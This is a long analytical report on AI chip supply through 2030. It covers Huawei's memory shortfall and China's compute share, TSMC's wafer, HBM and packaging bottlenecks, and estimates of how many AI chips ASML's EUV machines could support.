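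Huawei is short of HBM rather than logic dies. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm², enough for about 25 Ascend 950s at a 35% yield. Huawei would need fewer than 4,000 wafers a month for all the 950s in the table, and fewer than 13,000 even at a 10% yield. SMIC's advanced lines can probably process several times as many, although phone chips use much of that capacity.

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only just begun to make HBM. SemiAnalysis expects it to increase HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Until now Huawei has relied on more than ten million HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before the American restrictions began, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

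If Huawei could then use only Chinese HBM, its output would reach about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's. This scenario is probably too pessimistic, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR that need no HBM and make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. Huawei's plans include no more such chips, but those plans could change. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that the company presented a faster schedule for its AI chips in September.

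Large-scale HBM smuggling would help Huawei but not close its gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI considered an implausible case in which Huawei smuggled more than $40 billion worth of HBM, ten times as much as Chinese suppliers provided in 2028. Huawei's output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's.

Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese buyers want more of them than it can supply, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Chinese suppliers now have more than half of their home market for AI chips, but Nvidia's chips still lead in training the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

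### Where the computing power is

China has more computing power than Huawei's output alone would provide, because Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate based on global customs records and domestic production data. By that estimate, about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

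China's share is less certain because smugglers try to stay out of the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. Indictments and press investigations alone account for almost 300,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. Mismatched trade records can also point to smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

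Satellite images provide a separate check on Huawei's own chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the rooftop cooling units, estimated how much heat these could remove, and worked out how much power the computers inside could use. Blurred, coloured traces on some fans showed that they were turning, so the buildings were probably in use. The researchers then used Huawei's sales over time to judge which chips filled the racks.

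Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that three working buildings at Huawei's Horinger data centre hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). Only two other sites that Epoch found in China are likely to match or slightly exceed it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch expects the Horinger site to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

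### Chinese lithography machines

Even without EUV, SMIC depends on the Dutch company ASML, because its advanced processes run on ASML's immersion machines. Chinese companies bought many of these before export rules tightened, and China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Those machines will keep working for years if SMIC can get parts and maintenance. SMIC needs Chinese-made machines to expand much further or to withstand a ban on servicing.

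China's established lithography company, SMEE in Shanghai, has long sold machines for much older nodes. In September 2024 the Chinese industry ministry promoted a domestic DUV machine with a resolution of 65 nm and an overlay error of up to 8 nm. Advanced layers tolerate an overlay error of only about 3 nm, so multipatterning with that machine would be nearly hopeless. A year later the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. It was designed for 28 nm chips and resembled a machine that ASML introduced in 2008. SMIC hoped to use it with multipatterning to make 7 nm chips, though not in production before 2027.

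China's effort to build its own EUV machine is more ambitious. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype earlier that year. It filled almost an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Huawei coordinated the wider project. The team had taken parts from older ASML machines and struggled most with the optics, which Western companies get from Zeiss. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

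Generating EUV light is an important achievement, but a production machine also needs mirrors, stages and a source that runs at full power for months, and it has to expose thousands of wafers a week. Chinese companies also need suitable masks and resists. ASML's first prototypes already printed images, but it took another 13 years for EUV-made chips to appear in phones.

China may well be faster, because it knows that the method works and has hired people who helped to develop it. Its government can also pay for a machine that no commercial customer would accept. On the available evidence, the former ASML engineer's knowledge is very valuable but does not make up for the lack of Zeiss's optics. But "working chips" in 2028 or 2030 could mean a handful of test wafers, and volume production would take longer. In September 2026, Epoch AI expected China to start producing advanced lithography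 machines only after 2030, which seems reasonable.

### Do the controls slow China down?

Critics think the controls have sped up China's push for self-sufficiency. A Chinese chipmaker that could buy the best foreign tools had little reason to try unreliable domestic ones, but now it has no choice. American Affairs (2026), a policy journal, argues that the controls pushed the whole Chinese chip sector to advance faster, and that making its own chip equipment has become Beijing's top industrial priority. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) lists assumptions in American policy that might prove wrong, including the belief that controls would throttle Chinese chipmaking. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, has argued for selling China more chips so that it stays dependent on American technology.

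Defenders of the controls point to the performance gap between American and Chinese chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025 and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. It also notes that Huawei's own plans showed a 2026 chip weaker than its predecessor.

Both sides can be right, because greater effort does not have to make up for the tools China has lost. The controls on machines seem to have had the larger effect. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, and if ASML had delivered it and others like it, SMIC would probably be well past N+3 today. Controls on finished chips are more debatable, since they give Huawei a protected market and its revenue. But Beijing's reluctance to import the H200s in Hong Kong suggests that it would protect Huawei anyway, which weakens Huang's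 argument.

The effect may be different by 2030. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including rented and smuggled chips. If the US allows more access, the American lead falls from about sevenfold in 2027 to threefold or fivefold in 2030. If it enforces strict controls, the lead reaches twelvefold in 2027. By 2030, the lead under strict controls is seventeenfold if Chinese chip production grows slowly and fivefold if it grows quickly, so it depends mostly on whether CXMT and SMIC succeed in expanding production quickly.

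### Could quantity make up for quality?

China could in principle make up for weaker chips by making more of them. Matching Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents would take about 46 million Ascend 950DTs. At a 35% yield, that would require roughly 150,000 wafers a month, which is a huge number but conceivable for a country that builds fabs quickly. Getting enough HBM would be much harder, because Huawei would need about 190 times what Chinese suppliers will provide for its 950DTs in 2026.

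The chips also have to work together. Huawei's current system closely links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and Huawei's next system is due to link 8,192. Linking chips is arguably where Huawei is most competitive. But in a system that large, data travelling between distant chips has to share crowded connections, so the software must keep most traffic between nearby chips.

Weaker chips use more electricity for the same work. The Horinger site needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while a server full of real H100s needs about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At Horinger's rate, 23 million H100-equivalents would use 48 gigawatts. China is better placed than most countries to supply that much power. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, though most of this was wind and solar, which on average produce much less than their rated power. *In the AI race with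 the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes electricity as China's main strength against the United States.

Huawei also plans to get more out of old nodes by bonding one layer of logic on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two 5 to 7 nm-class layers would fit nearly as many transistors into an area as one layer at a much newer node. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding tools. Huawei says its first folded phone processor, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per area than the previous one. Large AI chips are harder to fold because both layers must work. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about half the stacks of two phone dies would work, but less than 2% of the stacks of two 800 mm² dies would. The layers also trap heat. Huawei doesn't plan a folded Ascend AI chip until 2030, and Nvidia should have its own stacked chips, made on a better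 process, about two years earlier.

Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's memory makers start two million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia will sell in 2026. Even in this case, old nodes would keep Huawei's output more than four years behind Nvidia's.

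## Which step limits the supply of AI chips today?

AI chips need logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging. For companies that can use TSMC's fabs, logic wafers at its N3 node probably became the scarcest of the three during 2026, although the other two are still short. Packaging was the scarcest from 2023 until early 2025, followed by HBM. Huawei, which can't use TSMC's fabs, is most short of memory.

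### Counting wafers, memory and packages

Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies (those from 3 to 5 nm-class processes).

Companies don't publish most of these quantities, so the researchers estimated both demand and supply. For demand, they started with chip sales and shifted the dates two to four months earlier, because components go into a chip well before it is sold. They added the unsold chips in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. Then they multiplied the number of chips by the silicon, memory and packaging each one needs, allowing for yield.

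Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates logic supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by a wafer price, about $20,000 for N3, and adding a little for other foundries. It bases the size of the HBM market on Micron's figure of $35 billion for 2025 and takes CoWoS capacity from analysts' reports. Most of these inputs are uncertain, so it repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Its N3 wafer counts for 2025 are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter, which is close for this kind of data.

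Hardly anyone except AI chip designers buys CoWoS or HBM, so they would use most of the supply even in a glut, and a 90% share does not prove that there was a shortage. The shares are more useful for judging how the designers could get more supply. They could outbid phone makers for logic wafers that TSMC was already producing, but they had to wait for new packaging and HBM capacity because there was almost nobody left to outbid.

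### Packaging, then memory

The packaging shortage began soon after ChatGPT's release. In September 2023, TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet only about 80% of its customers' demand for CoWoS. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers still used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity.

TSMC then expanded its CoWoS capacity quickly, from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later, and the four designers' share fell to roughly 80–85%. Packaging is easier to expand than logic because an interposer's wiring is much coarser than a chip's and needs no EUV. TSMC could also reuse old buildings, such as the disused display factory it bought in Tainan in 2024. The supply-chain report *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) puts the wait for packaging machines at seven to nine months or more. Building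 a fab takes much longer.

HBM became the main shortage in 2025. The four designers' share of it jumped in the first quarter, partly because Chinese buyers had left the market. Samsung alone had shipped those buyers an estimated seven million stacks in December 2024, just before American export controls stopped the trade. Their departure should have left more HBM for everyone else.

American demand soon absorbed the difference, largely because each new chip carries more memory. Nvidia's B300, a version of Blackwell, has 288 GB of HBM, compared with 141 GB in the older H200. By the second half of 2025 the four designers were using nearly the whole supply. All three HBM makers have since effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

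The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM now makes up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost.

### Why HBM takes so much silicon

SemiAnalysis estimates that a bit of HBM uses roughly three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM.

An HBM die has less room for memory cells because the vertical copper connections and the circuits that move data over many lines at once take up space.

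HBM makers also lose more of what they produce. A stack works only if all its dies work and every bond between them holds. If each added die has a 98% chance of success, a stack of 12 works 78% of the time and a stack of 16 only 72% (0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72). Customers also want very fast memory, so some dies good enough for a laptop fail the HBM tests.

The effects of HBM's lower density and lower yield multiply. If an HBM die stores half as many bits per square millimetre as ordinary DRAM, and manufacturers lose an extra third of the dies, each usable bit takes about three times as much wafer area (1 / (0.5 × 0.67) ≈ 3). SemiAnalysis thinks the ratio could approach four with HBM4, which has twice as many data lines as the previous generation.

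SemiAnalysis's figures for 2026 imply that HBM accounts for about 9% of DRAM bits. At three times the area per bit, it would use almost a quarter of DRAM wafers. Most new DRAM capacity is going into HBM, which leaves little growth for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. Servers also need more memory than before.

As a result, the price of ordinary DRAM has risen sharply. Memory makers used to earn more from HBM, but by March 2026 ordinary DRAM was about as profitable or more so. They now have less reason to switch more wafers to HBM, and AI companies will probably have to accept higher prices for 2027. In July, TSMC's chief executive said he was "really jealous" of a memory company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs), which was 86%. TSMC's own was 67.7%.

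The makers of consumer devices have had to raise prices or sell less. In March SemiAnalysis expected their shipments to fall by 10% to 15% in 2026. Longport, a news aggregator and a weak source, reports that Macquarie forecast an 11.6% fall in smartphone sales. Both forecasts are from early in the year, but TSMC has seen some of the effect. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told analysts that the market for PCs and phones had softened a little, while expensive phones were doing better. Memory is a smaller part of an expensive phone's price.

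Weak phone sales would free only a limited amount of production capacity for HBM. SemiAnalysis calculates that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would release DRAM equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, counted in bits. But the same wafers would yield only a third as many bits if used for HBM, enough to meet about a quarter of HBM demand. The 10% fall that SemiAnalysis considers more likely would free enough wafers to meet about a tenth.

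### Why logic wafers ran short in 2026

Until 2025 most AI processors used TSMC's N5 family, which includes the 4NP process used for Nvidia's Blackwell. Then Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium moved at almost the same time to N3, which phone and PC chips were already using. AMD had switched earlier. The CPUs and networking chips used alongside AI processors in data centres also moved to N3.

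SemiAnalysis estimated in March that all AI-related chips together would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026. It forecasts 86% for 2027. That forecast depends on sales plans that could change, and part of the increase would come from phone makers moving to N2 by choice.

AI companies can still get some N3 wafers by outbidding phone makers. SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips if a quarter of the wafers planned for phones in 2026 went to AI. That would be 12% of the 5.9 million chips Nvidia will probably sell this year, but Nvidia would also need to find memory and packaging for them. If AI does take 86% of N3 wafers in 2027, few will be left to buy away from other customers, and further growth will have to come from new capacity.

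TSMC invested cautiously in 2023 and 2024 and is now short of finished cleanroom space, so it can't catch up simply by ordering more machines. A cleanroom needs clean air, a floor that hardly vibrates, and pipes for gases, chemicals and very pure water, so the building has to be nearly complete before the first machine goes in. TSMC is closing two old fabs, which process smaller wafers, and will use the space to support its leading-edge production. Memory makers are also short of cleanroom space.

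For now, TSMC is trying to increase output from its existing fabs by raising productivity, moving some N3 steps to other fabs, and converting N5 machines to N3. The conversions add capacity for Rubin chips but take it from the N5 family, which makes Blackwell, so AI chip production grows somewhat less than N3 capacity does.

### Capacity now and planned

TSMC doesn't publish its monthly capacity for individual nodes or for packaging. The N3 and N2 figures below come from *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), a Korean article relaying Taiwanese reports of what TSMC told its suppliers. The CoWoS figures up to 2025 come from Epoch AI. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI gives 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, while *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), a translated summary of a Taiwanese report, gives 130,000. The CoWoS figures for 2027, from Chen, and for 2028, from AsiaAI.FYI, are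 also supply-chain reports.

| Wafers a month | N3 | N2 | CoWoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | – | – | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | – | – | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 120,000–130,000 | – | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026, expected | 180,000 | 90,000 | 90,000–130,000 |
| Mid-2027, planned | 210,000 | 110,000 | – |
| During 2027, planned | – | – | At least 200,000 |
| End of 2028, planned | – | – | 260,000 |

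The N3 figure for 2025 is plausible because Epoch AI's estimate for the last quarter, based on TSMC's revenue, is about 133,000 wafers a month. For N2, TSMC says only that annual capacity will more than double in 2027. The much smaller rise in the table is compatible with this because N2 production started only in late 2025 and was low for much of 2026.

N3 output also grew more than fivefold between early 2024 and late 2025, slightly faster than CoWoS. But that growth came from fabs TSMC had planned years earlier, mainly for phones and PCs. The N3 fabs it is adding because of AI will open later. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a translation of TSMC's October call with analysts, a new fab in Tainan should start volume production in the first half of 2027 and the second Arizona fab in the third quarter. A fab in Japan and another in Tainan should follow in 2028. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under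 construction worldwide, including packaging plants.

### Spending today, chips in 2028

TSMC invested $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. In July 2026 it raised that year's budget from at most $56 billion to between $60 billion and $64 billion. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so to meet that budget it must spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter, more than in any other quarter of 2026. Goldman Sachs expects it to invest $85 billion in 2027, and UBS expects $90 billion.

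This money buys few chips in the short run. Wei says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. In January, TSMC (2026) told analysts that the year's investment would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. The investment is aimed at output in 2028 and 2029. It also buys less capacity than it used to, since an N2 production line costs substantially more than an N3 line of the same size.

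Packaging is cheap compared with advanced processes. TSMC plans to spend 70% to 80% of its 2026 budget on advanced processes and 10% to 20% on packaging, testing, masks and some smaller items combined.

Wei has good reason to be careful with sums this large, because customers who fear a shortage tend to ask for more than they need, and several may be planning to win the same business. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC therefore also asks its customers' customers, mostly cloud companies, what they plan to build.

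So far the demand has been real. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Wei still saw a large gap between supply and demand in October. Wei couldn't say whether it would widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their orders while TSMC expands.

### Is packaging short again?

In March, SemiAnalysis called CoWoS packaging "tight but easing" and considered wafers the dominant bottleneck. In July, Wei said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that N3, N2 and CoWoS were all in short supply. TSMC may charge more for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

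Demand may have grown faster than SemiAnalysis expected, but TSMC also has little reason to keep spare packaging capacity. A packaging line earns nothing without logic wafers to package, so TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around its N3 output. If TSMC balances the two correctly, both will be fully booked, and a small error in either direction will change which one limits deliveries.

Packages are also getting larger. TSMC now makes interposers five times the size of a lithography machine's exposure field, or about 4,300 mm². A wafer has enough area for at most 16 of these, but fewer fit because rectangles don't fill a circle. TSMC is developing a 14-field version, of which at most five would fit. CoWoS capacity could therefore double without doubling the number of chips. TSMC is building a pilot line for CoPoS, which wastes less space by using rectangular panels.

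Customers have more alternatives for packaging than for the other two ingredients. The packaging specialists Amkor and ASE can do some of the work, and Google and Amazon have started to use a competing method from Intel. Wei welcomes these alternatives because they let TSMC sell more wafers, which bring in most of its revenue. N3 has no comparable substitute, and HBM has only three large suppliers.

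### When power was the tighter limit

For some buyers, the tightest limit has at times been outside the chip industry. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company could end up with chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with enough power. SemiAnalysis also lists data-centre power among the main constraints before the silicon shortage of 2026.

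By January 2026, at least one large cloud company had told Wei that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck, and that the cloud company had begun arranging its own power supply five or six years earlier. A customer that wants more chips has an obvious reason to say this, but TSMC has since sent its own teams to check on American data centres, and in October it reported that construction and power supply there were going well.

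## How many AI chips could present methods make a year by 2030?

In March 2026 Dylan Patel predicted that a shortage of EUV machines would become the tightest limit on AI chip production by 2028 or 2029, because ASML can't build the machines fast enough. He calculated that the machines in place by 2030 could make at most about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year, meaning enough chips to fill data centres that draw 200 gigawatts. That is ten times the roughly 20 gigawatts he expected American data centres to add in 2026.

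### Patel's calculation

Patel starts with the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips and counts how often an EUV machine must expose them.

| Type of wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.10 million |
| N5 logic | 6,000 | about 14 | 0.08 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 5 | 0.85 million |
| All | 231,000 | – | 2.03 million |

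He gives the wafer counts, the 20 exposures for N3 and a rounded total of 2 million. The exposure counts for the other two rows come from other sources and confirm his total. The lithography analyst Chen (2026), in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, cites five EUV layers for SK Hynix's newest DRAM and four for the previous generation. The N5 figure follows from Live in the Future's *Semiconductor Math*, a weak source that also puts N3 at 19 to 25 layers, depending on the variant, and N2 at 20 to 22.

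Patel assumes a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 591,000 exposures a year (75 × 8,760 × 0.9). Two million exposures therefore take 3.4 machines, which he rounds to 3.5. He counts 250 to 300 machines already in fabs, adds 70 for 2026 and 80 for 2027, and expects ASML's annual output to grow to just over 100 by 2030. That gives about 700 machines, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if they made only AI chips.

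By this measure, Sam Altman's goal is more realistic than Musk's. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of the machines. Musk hopes to put a terawatt a year in space, which would take 3,500 machines.

### Are the wafer counts right?

The 55,000 N3 wafers are the hardest input to check, because Patel doesn't break the figure down. If each Rubin processor, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 2.5 kilowatts, a gigawatt powers 400,000 processors, which contain 800,000 large dies. If about 60 dies fit on a wafer and 60% of them work, the processors need only about 22,000 wafers. Nvidia's CPUs, switches and networking chips are also moving to N3 and would account for some of the difference, but Patel's figure may be too high. If so, the limit in gigawatts is higher than Patel thinks.

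Memory could instead lower the limit. It already accounts for about 40% of the exposures, and each EUV layer that memory makers add to their DRAM requires another 170,000 exposures per gigawatt, an increase of 8%. Designers also keep putting more memory beside each processor.

### Why 75 wafers an hour, when the machine can do 220?

*EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a set of ASML conference slides, specifies at least 220 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800E, the current low-NA model. ASML now quotes 230. Patel's figure is only a third of that.

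One reason is that the specification applies to the newest machine under good conditions, with a clean collector mirror. Many machines in fabs are older. The three models before the 3800E are rated at 112, 135 and 160 wafers an hour, although ASML can speed up some of them.

Another is the dose, the light energy that each square centimetre of resist receives. The specification is for 30 millijoules. Fabs often need more, because random variation in where the photons land leaves flaws in the pattern when there is too little light. ASML specifies 170 wafers an hour for one older machine at 20 millijoules but only 135 at 30, so the extra 10 millijoules add 5.5 seconds to each wafer. If that relationship holds at higher doses, the same machine would manage about 83 wafers an hour at 60 millijoules. A machine that does 220 at the standard dose would drop to around 135 if it slowed in the same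 proportion.

The 90% in Patel's calculation accounts for breakdowns and maintenance, but not for the time a machine spends waiting for wafers, running tests and exposing wafers for research. It seems reasonable for breakdowns and maintenance alone. Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end* reports that ASML has set 90% as its next target for High-NA machines, which are still less reliable than the low-NA ones.

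Actual output has been lower than Patel's figure. *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023) uses ASML's totals to calculate that the average machine exposed 904 wafers a day in late 2022, which is less than 40 an hour. Maas and colleagues also show that only 51 machines exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022, although 127 were in place at the start of the year. The best machine averaged over 2,900 a day for a week, or about 120 an hour, so a well-run fab can do far better than the average.

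Chen thinks the machines' output is still low. In March 2026 SK Hynix placed an order worth about $8 billion, enough for roughly 40 machines. He assumes that half of them will add capacity for 100,000 DRAM wafers a month, each with five EUV layers. Each machine would then need to expose only 25,000 wafers a month, and he concludes that machines in production expose fewer than about 50 an hour. But SK Hynix may simply be ordering early for fabs it hasn't announced, which would be sensible when machines are scarce. Patel's figure of 75 an hour looks somewhat optimistic for the machines of 2022 and about right for those of 2026. It is probably too low for 2030, and he says he left out improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple.

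### How many machines will ASML build?

ASML has raised its production plans since Patel's interview. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 low-NA machines in 2026, planned 30% more for 2027, and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts this at about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML would pass 100 a year roughly two years earlier than Patel expected.

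The effect on the total is small because the machines last for many years, and each year's output adds little to what fabs already have. If the count starts at 275 machines and output stays at 110 a year after 2028, the total in 2030 would be 755 (275 + 65 + 85 + 110 + 110 + 110). That is 8% more than Patel's 700 and raises his limit from 200 gigawatts to 216. Even if ASML increased its output by 30% a year until 2030, the total would be only about 860.

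Both totals are also slightly too high, because reassembling a machine and producing its first wafers each take months, so a machine delivered in late 2030 makes no chips that year. Most chips sold in 2030 will come from the about 645 machines in place by the end of 2029.

In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, admitted that the planned increases would not meet demand in 2027 or 2028. Some customers wanted to order machines for 2029 and even 2030 (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). ASML is therefore looking for ways to build more machines in 2028 and beyond. It began work on a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, but its existing cleanrooms will have to deliver the increases for 2027 and 2028 (Hsiao, *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*, 2026). Production of Zeiss's mirrors is harder to expand,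 and *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026) describes Zeiss as hurrying to make more.

### Faster machines help more

The next low-NA model should expose 260 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). ASML will ship a few in 2027 and more from 2028. It also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs, which add capacity without a new building. Upgrades were the main reason its service business brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter, €400 million more than it had forecast.

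Further increases in wafers per hour depend on brighter light. The source in ASML's first prototype of 2010 produced one watt, and the strongest source now in commercial use produces 600. In February 2026 ASML demonstrated 1,000 watts. According to *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026), the company's engineers used stronger laser pulses, raised the number of tin droplets from 60,000 to 100,000 a second, and shaped each droplet before the main pulse. ASML sees no remaining obstacle to turning the demonstration into a product, and eventually expects 400 to 500 wafers an hour.

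TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output* (2026) reports on a Reuters interview in which an ASML executive predicted that an EUV machine would process about 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade. Two-thirds more light would yield only 50% more wafers, presumably because a brighter source doesn't shorten the time a machine spends loading and moving them. Chipmakers may also use some of the extra light for higher doses.

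To estimate how faster machines would affect total output, suppose that the 275 oldest machines are rated at an average of 160 wafers an hour, the 150 from 2026 and 2027 at 230, and the 330 after that at 260. The average rating in 2030 would then be 218, or 36% higher than at the start of 2026. If real output rises in proportion, Patel's 75 wafers an hour becomes 102, and the limit rises from 216 gigawatts to 293. That increase is almost five times what the extra 55 machines add, even without the 1,000-watt source.

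The share of exposures that goes to AI chips matters at least as much. At Patel's rates, 20 gigawatts of AI chips in 2026 use about 40 million exposures, a little under a quarter of what 300 machines can make in a year. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers take most of the rest.

| Machines in 2030 and their real speed | A quarter for AI | Half for AI | All for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 755 machines, 50 wafers an hour (Chen's upper figure) | 36 GW | 72 GW | 144 GW |
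| 700 machines, 75 an hour (Patel) | 50 GW | 100 GW | 200 GW |
| 755 machines, 75 an hour | 54 GW | 108 GW | 216 GW |
| 755 machines, 102 an hour | 73 GW | 147 GW | 293 GW |

### Would there be enough fabs to put them in?

An EUV machine is useful only if the rest of the fab can keep up with it. Making 200 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year would take over 900,000 N3 wafers a month, but TSMC plans about 320,000 a month for N3 and N2 together by mid-2027.

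TSMC's spending gives a rough idea of how much capacity it could have by 2030. If it invests about $62 billion in 2026, as budgeted, and $90 billion in each of the next two years, with three-quarters going to advanced processes, it will spend about $180 billion on them. At Electrek's estimate of $28 billion for every 50,000 wafers a month, that would buy capacity for about 320,000 wafers a month. Added to the 270,000 a month TSMC should have at the end of 2026, the total would be 590,000. If four-fifths of those wafers went to AI chips, they would be enough for about 100 gigawatts of chips a year.

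Samsung, Intel and perhaps Terafab would add some production, and some of TSMC's 2029 spending would come early enough to help. Still, this estimate is close to the 108 gigawatts that EUV machines would allow at today's speed if half of them were used for AI chips. Memory production would have to grow just as quickly. A hundred gigawatts would require 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month, around twice Samsung's present capacity.

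About 100 gigawatts in 2030 seems a reasonable central estimate, and 150 would require nearly everything to go well. EUV machines may be the tightest limit, as Patel expects, but fabs and memory are nearly as tight. If ASML doubled its output tomorrow, chipmakers would lack fab space for many of the machines.

### Why don't suppliers build more?

Chip equipment takes years to plan, and its makers have been through several booms that ended badly. Patel says suppliers keep telling him that his forecasts are too high, and that when he is right, they say the same about the next year's. Each company also plans for a little less than its customers ask for. Nvidia orders somewhat fewer chips than AI companies want, and its suppliers prepare for fewer still, so the makers of mirrors and lasers further down the chain plan for much less than the original demand.

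ASML has good reason to be careful. In 2023 it planned to ship 90 low-NA machines a year by 2025 or 2026, but in 2025 it shipped only 48 EUV machines of all kinds. If it had hired staff and ordered parts for 90, many of the staff would have had no work. In a Morningstar scenario where growth stalls again in 2029 and 2030, after the present expansion, ASML's 2029 earnings per share would be €57 instead of €77. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that a customer's interest in a future order is not a sale, while ASML has to commit money long before delivery.

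TSMC has the same worry on a larger scale. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about spending more than $50 billion in a year, and that spending it carelessly would be a disaster for the company. Stratechery argues that cloud companies bear the cost of this caution, and that their lost revenue could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of the decade. TSMC planned to increase its spending by about 32% in 2026, a smaller increase than its biggest customers made in their own spending.

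Having too few EUV machines would indeed cost far more than having too many. Patel puts the 3.5 machines needed for a gigawatt at $1.2 billion and the finished data centre at about $50 billion. Twenty surplus machines would cost roughly $7 billion and, if demand were high, would allow almost six more gigawatts a year, worth nearly $300 billion. The industry as a whole would therefore gain from some spare capacity, but ASML or a chipmaker would have to pay for it, while most of the benefit would go to Nvidia and the AI companies.

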